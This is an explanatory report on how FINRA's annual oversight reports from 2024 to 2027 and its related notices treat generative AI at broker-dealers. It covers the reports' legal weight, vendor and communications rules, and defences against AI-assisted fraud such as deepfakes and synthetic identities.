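# Generative AI in FINRA's Annual Regulatory Oversight Reports, 2024 to 2027

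## What are FINRA's oversight reports, and do they bind firms?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, not-for-profit organisation that regulates US broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or on their own account. It publishes an Annual Regulatory Oversight Report telling these firms what its examiners and investigators have found and which practices it has seen work. FINRA listed artificial intelligence among the new content of the 2024 edition. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code, got its own topic in the 2026 edition. How much weight a firm should give these passages depends on the report's standing and the older rules behind it.

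### A private regulator under the SEC

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation whose rules bind its members, the broker-dealers it oversees. FINRA says it writes rules, examines member firms for compliance with those rules and with federal securities law, enforces both, and registers the people who work at broker-dealers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

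That oversight extends to rulemaking. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-07* (2025), a request for comment on rules for the modern workplace, sets out the procedure. FINRA's board must authorise a rule change, and FINRA must then file it with the SEC under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Most filings go out for public comment, and only a few limited types take effect at once. Because the annual report is not a rule filing, FINRA can write about a new technology there whenever it likes but cannot use the report to impose a duty.

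### From two publications to one

Before 2021 FINRA published a Report on Examination Findings and Observations, which covered the results of past examinations, and a Risk Monitoring and Examination Program Priorities Letter, which named the areas it planned to review in the coming year. FINRA replaced both with a single report, released on 1 February 2021. The law firm Sidley's client note *FINRA Issues 2021 Report on Its Examination and Risk Monitoring Program* (2021) described the new report as a roadmap for preparing for examinations. The 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions were titled Report on FINRA's Examination and Risk Monitoring Program. In 2024 FINRA adopted the present title, which it said reflected closer integration among its supervision, market regulation and enforcement programmes and an effort to make the report more useful to firms.

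FINRA published the 2024 edition on 9 January 2024, according to a law-firm alert on Mondaq. The 2025 edition followed on 28 January 2025, according to *FINRA's 2025 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale (Nicolas, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025). FINRA then moved publication to the December before the edition's title year, releasing the 2026 edition on 9 December 2025, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, a client update from the law firm Debevoise (2025).

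FINRA chose the earlier date because firms plan their compliance work around the report and had asked to have it sooner. "We heard the industry loud and clear," said Ornella Bergeron, FINRA's acting head of member supervision, in a podcast quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools FINRA Releases Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Free Writings & Perspectives' *FINRA Publishes 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the December date is also closer to when the SEC releases its own examination priorities. The 2027 edition came out on 7 December 2026, further ahead of its title year than any previous edition. FINRA again said it wanted to give firms more time to plan, as Almazora (2026) reported in the InvestmentNews article *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

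### Findings, effective practices and considerations

According to the introduction to the 2026 report (FINRA, 2025), each topic has up to four parts. "Regulatory Obligations" briefly describes the laws and rules that apply. "Findings" come from recent examinations, market surveillance, investigations or enforcement, and include older problems that FINRA keeps encountering. "Effective Practices" are things FINRA has seen some firms do that may help others, depending on their size and business. "Additional Resources" is a reading list. FINRA also puts some material, usually new, in "callout" boxes within a topic.

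Of these, a finding matters most to a firm because it describes conduct that FINRA has measured against an existing obligation. One finding in the 2026 report concerns firms that read "selling compensation" too narrowly and so failed to recognise that some of their employees' transactions were private securities transactions. An effective practice, such as multi-factor authentication for logins, is something FINRA has seen in use and recommends. Listing it does not accuse firms of breaching an obligation, and a firm may have good reasons to protect its systems in another way.

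Much of the writing on AI is weaker than a finding or an effective practice. FINRA offers it as something firms "may want to consider", without claiming that any firm broke a rule or that the measure has worked anywhere. The 2021 report already used this form under the heading "Related Considerations", which JD Supra's *FINRA 2021 Exam Results and Priorities* describes as questions for firms to ask themselves. In 2024 FINRA explained in a footnote that these considerations were meant to help firms design or strengthen their compliance programmes. The guide to the 2025 report omits the heading. It lists "observations", meaning weaknesses in compliance programmes that could benefit from review, and "emerging and continuing trends and risks", meaning potential concerns (FINRA, 2025). The 2026 guide has neither label, but that year's topic on generative AI again offers points for firms to consider,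 and it contains no findings or list of effective practices.

FINRA does not strictly separate considerations from effective practices. In its generative AI section, the 2026 report lists a framework for supervision, governance or model risk management as something firms may want to consider. Nearly the same sentence appears in a box on technology management, among the effective practices FINRA has observed at member firms. So a consideration may well describe something firms already do; the label only means that FINRA is not presenting it there as an observed practice. The 2025 report also defined effective practices loosely, as "including those that FINRA has observed", so the term could cover practices FINRA had not observed. The 2026 definition covers only observed practices.

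### The disclaimer and the lawyers' reading

FINRA states in the 2026 edition that the report "does not create any new legal or regulatory requirements or new interpretations" of existing ones, and that it does not relieve firms of any existing obligations. FINRA adds that readers should not infer that it requires practices beyond existing law and rules, and that some of the content may not be relevant to a given firm. The 2025 edition has almost the same wording, and in both editions FINRA extends the point to its earlier findings reports and priorities letters.

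Law firms' advice to clients sounds different because it emphasizes what FINRA expects. Nicolas and colleagues call the 2025 report important because it identifies where FINRA is likely to focus in the coming months and gives insight into the controls and procedures FINRA expects firms to have. Debevoise describes the 2026 report's AI topic as "articulating expectations" for governance, testing and monitoring.

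These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the disclaimer concerns what can count as a violation and the lawyers are predicting what examiners will ask about. A disciplinary case has to rest on a rule or a statute, so a firm would not commit a violation merely by ignoring all the report's suggestions. FINRA's own statements give the lawyers good grounds for their prediction. One of the two publications that the report replaced was published to announce areas for review. In 2021 FINRA wrote that many of the areas in the new report were core responsibilities that its examination programme covers every year. FINRA also cautions that the report is not a complete inventory of the topics it will examine, which suggests that the report is a partial inventory.

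The report can also matter indirectly. FINRA's main rule on supervision requires a firm's system to be reasonable. Once FINRA has described a risk to the whole industry, a firm that overlooked it will have a harder time arguing that its system was reasonable. FINRA does not state this, and under the disclaimer, listing something in the report does not automatically make it required. But it is hard to see how a reasonableness standard could work otherwise, and a cautious compliance officer will act on that assumption.

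The lawyers' reading can go too far, though. Plyler (2025) writes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, a post on a blog of the law firm Covington, that firms "should implement regular testing" of generative AI tools and monitor their inputs and outputs. FINRA's text lists both measures among the things that firms may want to consider. Plyler's wording is sensible advice to a client, but it overstates what FINRA demands.

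### How an old rule reaches a new tool

FINRA can leave its AI passages tentative because it holds that the binding rules already apply. It describes those rules as "technologically neutral," meaning that they and the securities laws govern a firm's use of generative AI as they do any other tool. FINRA reminded firms of their existing obligations in Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024. It repeats the position in the 2026 report, where it names supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing as areas that generative AI can affect.

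For example, Rule 3110, on supervision, requires each member firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the securities laws and FINRA's rules, and FINRA expects the system to fit the firm's business. If a firm uses a language model to screen its brokers' emails for signs of misconduct, the rule applies without having to mention language models, because the screening is part of the supervisory system. Whether the system is reasonably designed then depends partly on how many bad messages the model misses, whether it flags harmless ones, and whether anyone at the firm checks its results. A firm that started using the model without testing it would have trouble defending the system's design, whoever built the model.

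FINRA makes the point mildly in the 2026 report, writing that if a firm relies on generative AI in its supervisory system, its policies "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model". Seven months later, FINRA used firmer wording in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a proposal on communications with the public. It wrote that generative AI communication tools can be part of a reasonably designed system "provided they are vetted, tested and monitored". That reads as a condition, but the notice is a request for comment and, like the annual report, is not a rule.

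Because its rules are technology-neutral, FINRA does not have to rewrite them for every new product, but nobody tells firms in advance how much testing is enough. A standard such as "reasonably designed" is easy to apply to a machine. A rule that requires a particular person to take a particular step is harder to apply, and FINRA has begun to propose changes to rules of that kind.

### FINRA Forward and the rules on AI

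In spring 2025 FINRA launched FINRA Forward, a set of initiatives that includes a broad review of its rules. The review's main document on AI that year was Regulatory Notice 25-07, published on 14 April 2025. In the notice, FINRA acknowledged that generative AI may raise questions under existing rules and asked firms what trouble they had keeping records of chatbot conversations and AI-written meeting transcripts or summaries. One source of the difficulty is that the SEC's recordkeeping rule requires broker-dealers to preserve communications relating to their "business as such" but does not define that phrase. FINRA also asked whether its rules on communications with the public needed changing for new technologies, but it did not propose any rule text in the notice.

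FINRA's Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, contains a proposal that names AI. The proposal concerns Rule 2210, which requires a registered principal (a supervisor with the appropriate qualification) to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A retail communication is a written communication that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA concedes that the approval requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated text. Whether it applies depends on how widely the text is distributed and whether it recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products. A chatbot's output may fall into any of the rule's three categories of communication, and AI can produce text faster and in greater volume than principals can comfortably read. Commenters added that mandatory human approval is poorly suited to extensive use of AI for review.

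FINRA's proposal would let each firm decide, in written procedures, which categories of retail communication need approval in advance. A firm that did not review everything beforehand would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and check afterwards that staff followed the procedures. The proposal lists eight factors for firms to weigh, including the product's complexity, the qualifications of whoever prepared the communication, and how it is distributed. The list is technologically neutral and does not mention AI, even though AI is one of the stated reasons for the change. Content standards would not change, and firms would remain responsible for every communication, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

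Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) ranks the proposal among the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise the supervision of broker-dealer communications. FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, but the figures in its notice leave room for doubt. Between 2023 and 2025 its staff reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms had filed before first use and 172,898 that they had filed afterwards, and judged 24 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second noncompliant. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so the noncompliant ones should already have passed the check that FINRA wants to relax. This could mean that universal approval achieves little, or that more noncompliant material would reach customers if fewer communications needed approval. The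 figures do not separate AI-written material from the rest. In the same notice, FINRA asked firms how they use AI to write, review and approve communications, and how they supervise it.

Other parts of the rule review have progressed further. In February 2026 the SEC approved raising the limit on gifts from $100 to $300 per recipient per year (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). By October it had also approved a change to Rule 2210 that lets broker-dealers share targeted returns with investors (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). Neither change is about AI, but a planned filing on fraud is more closely related. In Notice 25-07, FINRA warned that AI tools make scams harder to recognise and asked whether firms should be able to hold suspicious transactions for longer and for more kinds of customer. The resulting proposal would create a new ten-day delay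 for suspected fraud (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*).

Comments on Notice 26-14 closed on 11 September 2026. The proposal can take effect only after FINRA's board authorises a rule change and FINRA files it with the SEC. Until then, the existing approval requirement applies to AI-generated retail communications on the same terms as any others.

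## What did the 2024 and 2025 reports say about firms' and vendors' use of AI?

The 2024 report had one page on firms' own use of AI, at the end of the topic on cybersecurity and technology management, under the heading "Emerging Risk: Artificial Intelligence". That year FINRA used "emerging risk" to label potential concerns, so the passage did not accuse any firm of breaking a rule. In the January 2025 report, FINRA moved the subject to a new topic on outside vendors. Much of its advice there concerned AI that firms buy or that vendors add to software the firms already have.

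### One page in 2024

FINRA wrote that broker-dealers were exploring and deploying generative AI, in-house or through third parties, to work more efficiently and serve customers better. It raised concerns about accuracy, privacy, bias and intellectual property. It also warned that AI could affect "virtually every aspect" of a firm's regulatory obligations and told firms to consider these effects before deploying it.

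The passage then lists eleven areas that deserve particular attention. Three concern dealings with customers: communications with the public, research, and Regulation Best Interest, the SEC rule that brokers must put a retail customer's interests first when they recommend an investment. Three more are anti-money laundering, cybersecurity and the protection of customer information. The other five concern how a firm runs itself: supervision, books and records, business continuity, vendor management, and model risk management (checking that the models a firm relies on are sound). FINRA expands only on model risk management, which it says includes testing, data integrity and governance, and explainability.

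FINRA does not explain how AI might cause problems in any of these areas or what a firm should do about them. A compliance officer could still use the list to identify which areas to check for a given AI tool. For example, a purchased tool that drafts research notes would raise questions about at least research, communications, record-keeping and vendor management. The list was not entirely new. The law firm Mintz (2024) pointed out that FINRA had already identified model risk management, customer information and vendor management as challenges in a June 2020 report on AI in the securities industry.

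Earlier in the same topic, FINRA asked firms several questions about vendors without mentioning AI. It asked how they assess a vendor's risks when they take it on and afterwards, whether they could identify everything a vendor supplies if that vendor suffered a breach, and whether they cut off former vendors' access to their systems.

### Regulatory Notice 24-09

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), published on 27 June between the two editions, gave more detail on uses of AI and firms' duties. The promising uses it describes include helping staff search the firm's policies and forms, summarise its research, or draw facts about a company from SEC filings and earnings call transcripts. A model could also summarise possible evidence of insider trading or market abuse for human compliance staff. The notice adds exploitation by criminals to the four concerns named in January.

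The notice is firmer on supervision than the 2026 report. If a firm uses generative AI to review electronic correspondence, for example, the notice says its procedures "should address" technology governance, including model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the reliability and accuracy of the model. The equivalent sentence in the 2026 report uses only the "may consider" quoted earlier. The notice carries the same disclaimer as the annual reports, so its "should" reflects FINRA's view of what the supervision rule already requires. A firm would be unwise to drop these subjects from its procedures because of the softer wording, especially as the 2026 report still refers readers to the notice.

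FINRA also wrote that its rules apply whether a firm develops a tool itself or uses someone else's, "including through embedded features in existing third-party products". A firm can therefore become responsible for supervising generative AI that it never decided to buy. The notice says that firms should evaluate these tools before deploying them, but it does not discuss cases where the vendor deploys them.

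The rules that apply depend on how a firm uses an AI tool. FINRA did not settle which rules apply to most specific uses, but it said it would consider further guidance on them. In the meantime, firms could ask FINRA to interpret a rule, talk to the FINRA analyst who monitors them, or email suggestions for changing the rules.

### The 2025 box on AI

In the 2025 report, FINRA gave AI a callout box, "Artificial Intelligence: Continuing and Emerging Trends", inside the new topic on third-party risk. It reported that firms were "proceeding cautiously" with generative AI, generally by exploring or introducing vendor-supported tools to make internal work more efficient. It gave three examples:

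- summarising several sources of information in one document;
- analysing separate sets of data together, for instance to check reported transactions against the source documents;
- helping employees find the relevant part of a policy or procedure.

None of these uses necessarily involves showing customers AI-generated text, which fits the description of firms as cautious. Errors could still do harm. If a tool wrongly confirms that a transaction report is correct, the mistake remains, and an employee who receives an inaccurate version of a policy may violate the actual policy.

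It is hard to tell how reliable this account is. In November 2023, FINRA sent firms a questionnaire about their vendors, especially those behind mission-critical systems, that included questions about AI the vendors supply. It followed up on the answers, and further outreach was still under way when the report came out. FINRA also used the answers to alert firms quickly to cyberattacks and other events at vendors that might affect them. According to the 2026 report, FINRA asked firms in January 2025 to update the information.

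The 2025 report gives no figures from the questionnaire, and FINRA does not say how much it relied on the answers when it described firms as cautious. If it relied on them heavily, that would help explain why vendor-supplied tools are so prominent in its account, because a questionnaire about vendors would collect little information about what firms build themselves.

The rest of the box mainly lists points that firms "may want to consider". These include how to supervise generative AI use, both across the enterprise and by individual employees, and how to identify and reduce risks such as inaccuracy and bias. The distinction between enterprise and individual use matters because a firm can control its approved tools closely and still miss a broker who uses a personal chatbot account for work.

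FINRA also suggests that a firm's cybersecurity programme might cover leaks of customers' personal information, or the firm's own confidential information, through prompts. An employee can cause such a leak without a hacker being involved, for example by pasting a client's letter, including the account number, into a chatbot to shorten it. The letter is then on another company's servers, and its handling depends on that company's terms.

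The box describes two ways that firms get AI from vendors. A firm may deploy a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model. FINRA names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as suppliers, and also lists open-source models. Alternatively, a software vendor may add generative AI to a product it already sells, and the firm may not know which model the new feature uses or which company runs it.

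Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) turned these points into advice for clients. It suggested that firms be clear about what type of AI a vendor's product involves, then consider drawing up a checklist of risks to go through before engaging an AI vendor. Such a checklist helps a firm choose a vendor, but the firm would have to go through it again to catch features the vendor adds later.

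### AI-written messages and claims about AI

FINRA dealt separately with AI in communications with the public. In May 2024 it added two answers on AI to its published questions and answers about Rule 2210, which covers these communications. One answer concerns how a firm should supervise chatbot communications with investors, according to Free Writings' *Frequently Asked Questions for FINRA Member Firms on AI Use* (2024). FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists the rule's three categories: correspondence, retail communications and institutional communications. The category of a chatbot's messages depends on the type and number of recipients, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*.

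In Financial Planning's *FINRA officials weigh firms' use of AI, finfluencers*, FINRA official Sochard said that material from a chatbot or language model must be fair and balanced and must not mislead. Sochard was reluctant to say how FINRA's 2008 guidance on ghostwriting applies to AI-generated text.

The 2025 report restates this guidance as three effective practices. FINRA suggests that firms review customer communications that generative AI wrote or helped to write, to make sure they comply with securities law and FINRA's rules. It also suggests that firms using AI chatbots with investors supervise the conversations appropriately and keep the chat sessions as SEC and FINRA rules require. Finally, retail communications that mention AI tools, AI services or products managed by AI should accurately describe how the technology is used and balance the benefits with the risks.

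The label "effective practice" is misleading here because some of what it covers is mandatory. A firm may choose how to review its AI-written messages, but they must comply with the content standards, and the firm must keep any chat records the rules cover. An advertisement that calls a portfolio service "AI-driven" when the software only applies a fixed formula would be a problem under the ordinary ban on misleading statements, even without the report. To prevent this, Debevoise recommended that firms adopt a single definition of AI, for internal and external use, that matches what their systems can do. Otherwise the marketing department may call something AI that the compliance department has never reviewed as AI.

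### What to ask a vendor

The 2025 report adds a topic on third-party risk, which begins with firms' existing duty to supervise the functions that vendors perform for them. FINRA then lists practices for every stage of a vendor relationship, several of which are relevant to AI.

A firm might ask potential vendors whether their products or services incorporate generative AI. If they do, the firm might review the contract and request any amendments it needs to meet its regulatory obligations. FINRA gives the example of a clause that prohibits sensitive firm or customer information from entering the vendor's "open-source Gen AI tool".

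That phrase is awkward in a contract. "Open-source" normally describes software or models that anyone may download and run, and a vendor can run such a model on its own closed servers without passing data to anyone. A proprietary chatbot run by an outside company may pose a greater danger. FINRA does not define the term, but is presumably worried about tools that expose data to outsiders. A clause that copied the example literally would omit proprietary models. A safer clause would specify who may receive the data, how long they may keep it and whether they may train models on it, whatever the model's licence.

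FINRA also recommends reviewing a tool's default settings and adjusting them if necessary, such as by disabling a chat feature or checking that the firm is capturing communications for supervisory review. This matters for AI because a vendor may supply a new feature that is turned on by default. An inventory of the services, systems and software components that vendors provide lets a firm quickly identify what a breach or outage would affect. FINRA also addresses the vendor's own vendors, which it calls fourth-party vendors, when they may handle the firm's data. A company that supplies a model to a software vendor can easily be a fourth-party vendor.

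In the 2026 report, FINRA kept all these points but changed the wording of most of them.

| Subject | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in the product | Ask potential vendors whether they incorporate it | Assess the vendor's use of it, within initial and ongoing due diligence on vendors that support mission-critical systems |
| Contract | Evaluate it and request amendments as necessary | Ensure that it complies with regulatory obligations; same example of a clause |
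| Default settings | Review and adjust them, with a chat feature as an example | Review and adjust them, without examples |
| Inventory | List services, systems and components | Record versions too, and list the types of firm data that vendors access or store |
| Vendors' own vendors | Address their use, listed as an observation | Assess their risk, listed as an effective practice |

The most useful change is the move from asking potential vendors whether they use generative AI to ongoing due diligence, because a vendor that truthfully answered "no" in 2023 may have added it since. Recording software versions helps for the same reason. However, the 2026 wording is narrower in one respect, because it ties the generative AI check to vendors that support mission-critical systems, whereas the 2025 practice covered potential vendors in general. This matters because non-critical office tools can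 also handle a lot of customer data.

SEC rules require some of this oversight. In May 2024 the SEC amended Regulation S-P, its rule on protecting customer information. As FINRA explained in the 2025 report, firms must now have written policies reasonably designed to require oversight of service providers, including through due diligence and monitoring. Larger firms had to comply by December 2025 and smaller ones by 3 June 2026. The amendments do not require firms to ask FINRA's questions about AI, but a firm that never asks what a vendor does with customer data will struggle to show that it oversees the vendor.

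### A hypothetical case: the summary feature

Suppose a broker-dealer with sixty employees has used the same video-call software for client meetings for four years. The vendor then releases an update that turns on AI summaries by default. After each call, the software transcribes the conversation, sends the transcript to a language model and emails a summary to all participants, including clients.

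Under Notice 24-09, FINRA's rules apply to the new feature even though the firm did not buy an AI tool. The vendor has already deployed the feature, so the firm can't evaluate it beforehand. The firm first has to find out that the feature exists. Its question to the vendor four years ago won't help with that, but a record of software versions might, if someone reads the release notes when the version changes. The firm may also have left this vendor out of its ongoing checks because it did not consider the vendor mission-critical. FINRA gives trading, clearing, settlement, cybersecurity and technology services as examples of key systems, and notes that key systems vary from firm to firm.

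When the compliance officer learns of the feature, the sensible first step is to switch it off for the whole firm while she investigates. This follows FINRA's recommendation to review default settings, and it stops new transcripts from reaching the model. She then asks the vendor which company runs the model, what that company keeps and for how long, and whether anyone trains on the transcripts. If an outside company runs the model, the firm now has a fourth-party vendor that receives its clients' conversations about their savings. The contract predates the feature and probably does not cover this, so she asks for an amendment.

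The vendor may refuse to amend the contract, since a firm of sixty people has little bargaining power over a large software company. FINRA does not say what a firm should do in that case. In practice, the firm leaves the feature off. If the vendor does not allow that, the firm has to consider using other software for client calls.

If the answers are satisfactory, she still needs to know whether the summaries are accurate. She can run the feature on a few dozen internal or staged calls and compare the results with the recordings. Even a small error in a summary could lead a broker to recommend something unsuitable, which would raise questions under Regulation Best Interest. For example, a client who says "I could live with a small loss, but not this year" may appear in the summary as willing to accept losses.

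A summary that the firm's system emails to a client is probably a written communication under Rule 2210, most likely correspondence, and a wrong statement about an investment's risk could be misleading even though no employee wrote it. She might therefore allow summaries only for internal use, require the broker to correct each one before saving it, and have a supervisor check a sample every month. It is less clear whether the firm must keep internal summaries, because the SEC's record-keeping rule does not settle which of them count as business communications, so the cautious choice is to keep them all. Finally, she would write these arrangements into the firm's supervisory procedures and add meeting transcripts to the inventory of data that vendors hold.

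If nobody had noticed the update for three months, the firm would have sent clients summaries that no one had reviewed, and it might have kept no copies. Whether its supervision was still reasonable would depend largely on how it had been checking for such changes. If it reviewed its vendors' updates every quarter and found the feature at the next review, it would have a fair defence. Without such a process, it could say little except that the vendor had not told it, and FINRA had warned in June 2024 that its rules cover features embedded in existing products.

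## What do the reports say about fraud and cyberattacks that use generative AI?

FINRA named criminals' exploitation of generative AI as a concern in Notice 24-09. In the 2025 report, it added a callout box on the subject, "Emerging Risk: Adversarial Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence", to the topic on anti-money laundering, fraud and sanctions. FINRA wrote that bad actors were increasingly exploiting generative AI in ways that "amplify" threats to investors, firms and markets. "Amplify" is accurate because all six schemes in the box are older than generative AI.

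### Six older frauds

An investment club scam starts with a social media advertisement in which a well-known finance personality seems to recommend a club. The club meets on an encrypted messaging app, where the fraudsters persuade victims to buy thinly traded shares. Besides using the celebrity's name and photograph in the advertisement, fraudsters can now use generative AI to produce audio and video of the celebrity making the pitch. FINRA calls such highly realistic AI-generated media deepfakes.

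In new account fraud, a criminal opens an account with a stolen or invented identity. In an account takeover, the criminal gains access to a customer's existing account. Criminals can use generative AI to create malware, identity documents and matching pictures. FINRA's example is a photo of an AI-created person holding an AI-created ID. With access to an account, the criminal may steal the money, move the holdings to another broker, manipulate a share price or spend "instant funds", the credit that some firms extend before a deposit has settled.

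Business email compromise and ransomware attacks often begin with phishing messages, which trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. In business email compromise, criminals get into a firm's email accounts and trick employees into wiring money. Mass phishing messages used to be generic, which helped careful employees spot them, but a language model can write a different one for each employee at almost no cost. For ransomware, FINRA also mentions fake phone and video calls used to trick people, and AI-enhanced malware that locks or copies a firm's data so that the attackers can demand payment.

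Imposter scams use websites that pose as real firms or brokers to attract investors' money. FINRA does not explain what AI adds to these scams, but presumably AI lets one person put up many polished sites quickly. In market manipulation, fraudsters take a position in a company's shares and then spread false information to move the price. A generated image or video makes the rumour look like news. For example, a fake clip of a factory fire might depress the owner's share price long enough for someone who had bet on a fall to profit.

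In the box, FINRA suggests only that firms consider telling employees and customers about these risks and how to reduce them. Its more practical advice is elsewhere in the report.

### Malware and unskilled attackers

The 2025 topic on cybersecurity lists three criminal uses of generative AI. One is fake content, such as imposter sites, false identity documents and deepfakes, which overlaps with the box. Another is polymorphic malware, malicious software that keeps changing its form to avoid detection. Many security products compare a file with known malicious ones, and a program that rewrites itself may match none of them. Criminals had such malware long before language models, and FINRA describes no case in which a model produced it.

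FINRA also warns that people without technical ability can use AI models to develop malicious tools and become "sophisticated cybercriminals". It separately lists "cybercrime-as-a-service", in which skilled criminals sell tools to less skilled ones. Both lower the skill an attacker needs, but someone who can get a model to write the tool doesn't have to find and pay a seller.

The 2026 report lists the same three uses almost word for word but introduces them differently. FINRA said in the 2025 report that it had "observed" these threats, but in the 2026 report it said it was "aware" of them "through a variety of partnerships" and described them as "potentially posing threats to firms". FINRA gives no reason for the change. The newer wording suggests that at least some of the information came from outside FINRA's own examinations, which makes it weaker evidence of what is happening at broker-dealers.

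### What FINRA changed in 2026

In the 2026 report, FINRA replaced the box on adversarial use with a narrower one under the same topic, "Continuing Risk: New Account Fraud and Account Takeovers". The report still covers most of the other schemes, but FINRA seldom connects them with AI.

| Scheme in the 2025 box | Treatment in the 2026 fraud and cybersecurity topics |
|---|---|
| Investment club scams | In a box on external fraud, which mentions celebrities' likenesses but not AI |
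| New account fraud and account takeovers | In the new box, with four uses of AI |
| Business email compromise | No entry of its own; AI-tailored phishing appears as a threat to investors |
| Ransomware | Among the observed cyber threats, without AI |
| Imposter sites | Among the observed cyber threats, and again as an example of AI-generated content |
| Market manipulation | In a box on small-company shares, without AI |

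FINRA cautions that removing content from the report does not mean it has lost regulatory importance, so the 2025 box is still worth reading.

The new box is more specific about methods. Fraudsters might use AI to analyse an investor's social media activity and write a highly personal phishing email. They can clone the investor's voice and persuade the firm to grant or change access to an account. They can generate driver's licences, professional credentials and bank statements. If a firm asks customers for a selfie, they can make a deepfake from pictures on a customer's social media. The main addition is the use of a cloned voice to impersonate a customer by phone; the 2025 box had mentioned fake audio of celebrities and fake calls in ransomware attacks.

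In the 2026 report, FINRA also described a new use for hijacked accounts. The criminal sells the customer's investments and spends the proceeds on shares of a small company to push up their price. Withdrawal limits would not stop this, because the money never has to leave the account.

### Stolen broker logins in 2027

That pattern had grown by the 2027 report. According to Almazora, FINRA saw a notable increase in account takeovers over the past year, and criminals were increasingly using the logins of registered representatives, the brokers who deal with customers. The logins are for platforms run by clearing firms, which settle trades and typically hold the assets for smaller broker-dealers. A stolen broker login opens every account the broker handles, rather than just one customer's accounts. Criminals use this access to push up the prices of small-company shares or thinly traded options.

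FINRA said attackers gain access through phishing websites, emails and text messages ("smishing"). The messages impersonate firms and their employees. Almazora does not report that FINRA attributed the rise to AI, though language models would help to write such messages. InvestmentNews lists deepfake scams among the compliance risks in the 2027 report but does not explain how they work or how often firms encounter them.

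### How common is AI-enabled fraud?

FINRA says in both its 2025 and 2026 reports that criminals are "increasingly" using generative AI. The fraud and cybersecurity topics in those reports give no figures for AI-enabled fraud, such as the number of cases, total losses or its share of all fraud.

The statistics FINRA cites cover all fraud, whether or not it involved generative AI. In 2025 it cited an FBI report in which investment fraud was the costliest crime tracked by the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2026 it cited a later edition, in which fraud again accounted for the largest reported losses. FINRA also cited FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, on fraud in transfers through the Automated Clearing House, a US payment network. Securities and futures firms reported this suspicious activity more than any other in their filings from 2014 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared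 only near the end of that period.

It would be hard for firms to separate out the cases that involve AI. A firm often sees only the end of an attack, such as a correct password entered from an unfamiliar place. The phishing email that captured the password went to the customer, and even someone who has the email may not be able to tell whether a model wrote it. Identity documents and selfies are easier to check because the firm has the files. Firms could at least count the fakes they catch when customers open accounts, though that count would leave out the most convincing fakes.

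Some of FINRA's findings concern failures that criminals can exploit without any AI. In its 2026 report, FINRA says that firms automatically approved accounts even though the applicant's Social Security number was invalid or belonged to someone else, in some cases a dead person. Such firms should fix their basic identity checks before they buy tools to detect deepfakes.

### The defences

These findings are based on binding rules. FINRA's Rule 3310 requires firms to have a written anti-money-laundering programme. The SEC's Regulation S-ID requires firms with covered accounts, which include ordinary brokerage accounts, to have a written programme against identity theft. Both rules let firms choose most of their methods.

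For accounts opened online, FINRA suggests asking for either several documents or a combination of documentary evidence, such as a driver's licence, and non-documentary evidence, such as a credit bureau record. The combination is a better defence against generative AI. Someone who can generate a licence can also generate a matching bank statement, as the box in FINRA's 2026 report implies. A record that the firm gets from a credit bureau is harder to fake because the applicant doesn't supply it.

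The 2026 report added multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password, to its effective practices for cybersecurity. FINRA recommends it for customers, staff and contractors, so it is also relevant to stolen broker logins. A fraudster cannot get the code on a customer's phone with a cloned voice alone, but may still use the voice to persuade a call-centre employee to reset the login. A phishing site can also collect the code from the victim.

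Firms can also watch for new internet domains that imitate theirs, then report them and warn affected customers. In 2026 FINRA extended this to social media accounts that impersonate staff. The method works equally well whether a person or generative AI built the fake site.

FINRA's advice on warnings also became more specific. It suggests training employees, especially those who take on new customers, in the latest AI capabilities and in spotting repetitive patterns when several accounts are opened. Training on the patterns is probably more useful, since deepfakes keep getting harder to recognise by eye. FINRA also suggests telling customers about identity-theft protection and reminding them to change their passwords, particularly after a known data breach.

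FINRA encourages cybersecurity staff to coordinate with anti-money-laundering staff. One team may notice a strange login and the other a strange transfer, and neither may look alarming alone. According to the 2026 findings, some firms had no reasonable procedure for passing on information about account takeovers that another department had detected. A takeover may legally require the firm to file a suspicious activity report.

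### Does a likeness check stop a generated face?

FINRA's 2025 report recommends likeness checks, in which a firm asks an applicant to upload a photo or video of themselves and compares it with identity documents they recently submitted. The report also warns that fraudsters can use generative AI to fake both the person and the ID that person is holding.

Comparing an applicant's selfie with the photo on a driver's licence works well against a thief who has stolen the licence, because he cannot produce the owner's face. But a thief can also invent a customer by generating a face and using it for both a false licence and the selfie. The two images will match, perhaps better than those of an honest applicant whose licence photo is nine years old. He can do the same with a real customer's face copied from social media. A match shows that the same face appears in both images, but it is weak evidence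 of who is applying if the applicant could have made both.

A likeness check therefore needs support from evidence the applicant does not control. Suitable measures listed by FINRA include follow-up questions based on credit records, comparison across several outside vendors, and a check of whether the application came from somewhere near the customer's stated address. FINRA also says that automated verification tools should be reasonably designed to detect synthetic identities. Its advice is defensible because it presents likeness checks as one additional method among many, but it does not tell firms which combinations would work against the fraud it describes.

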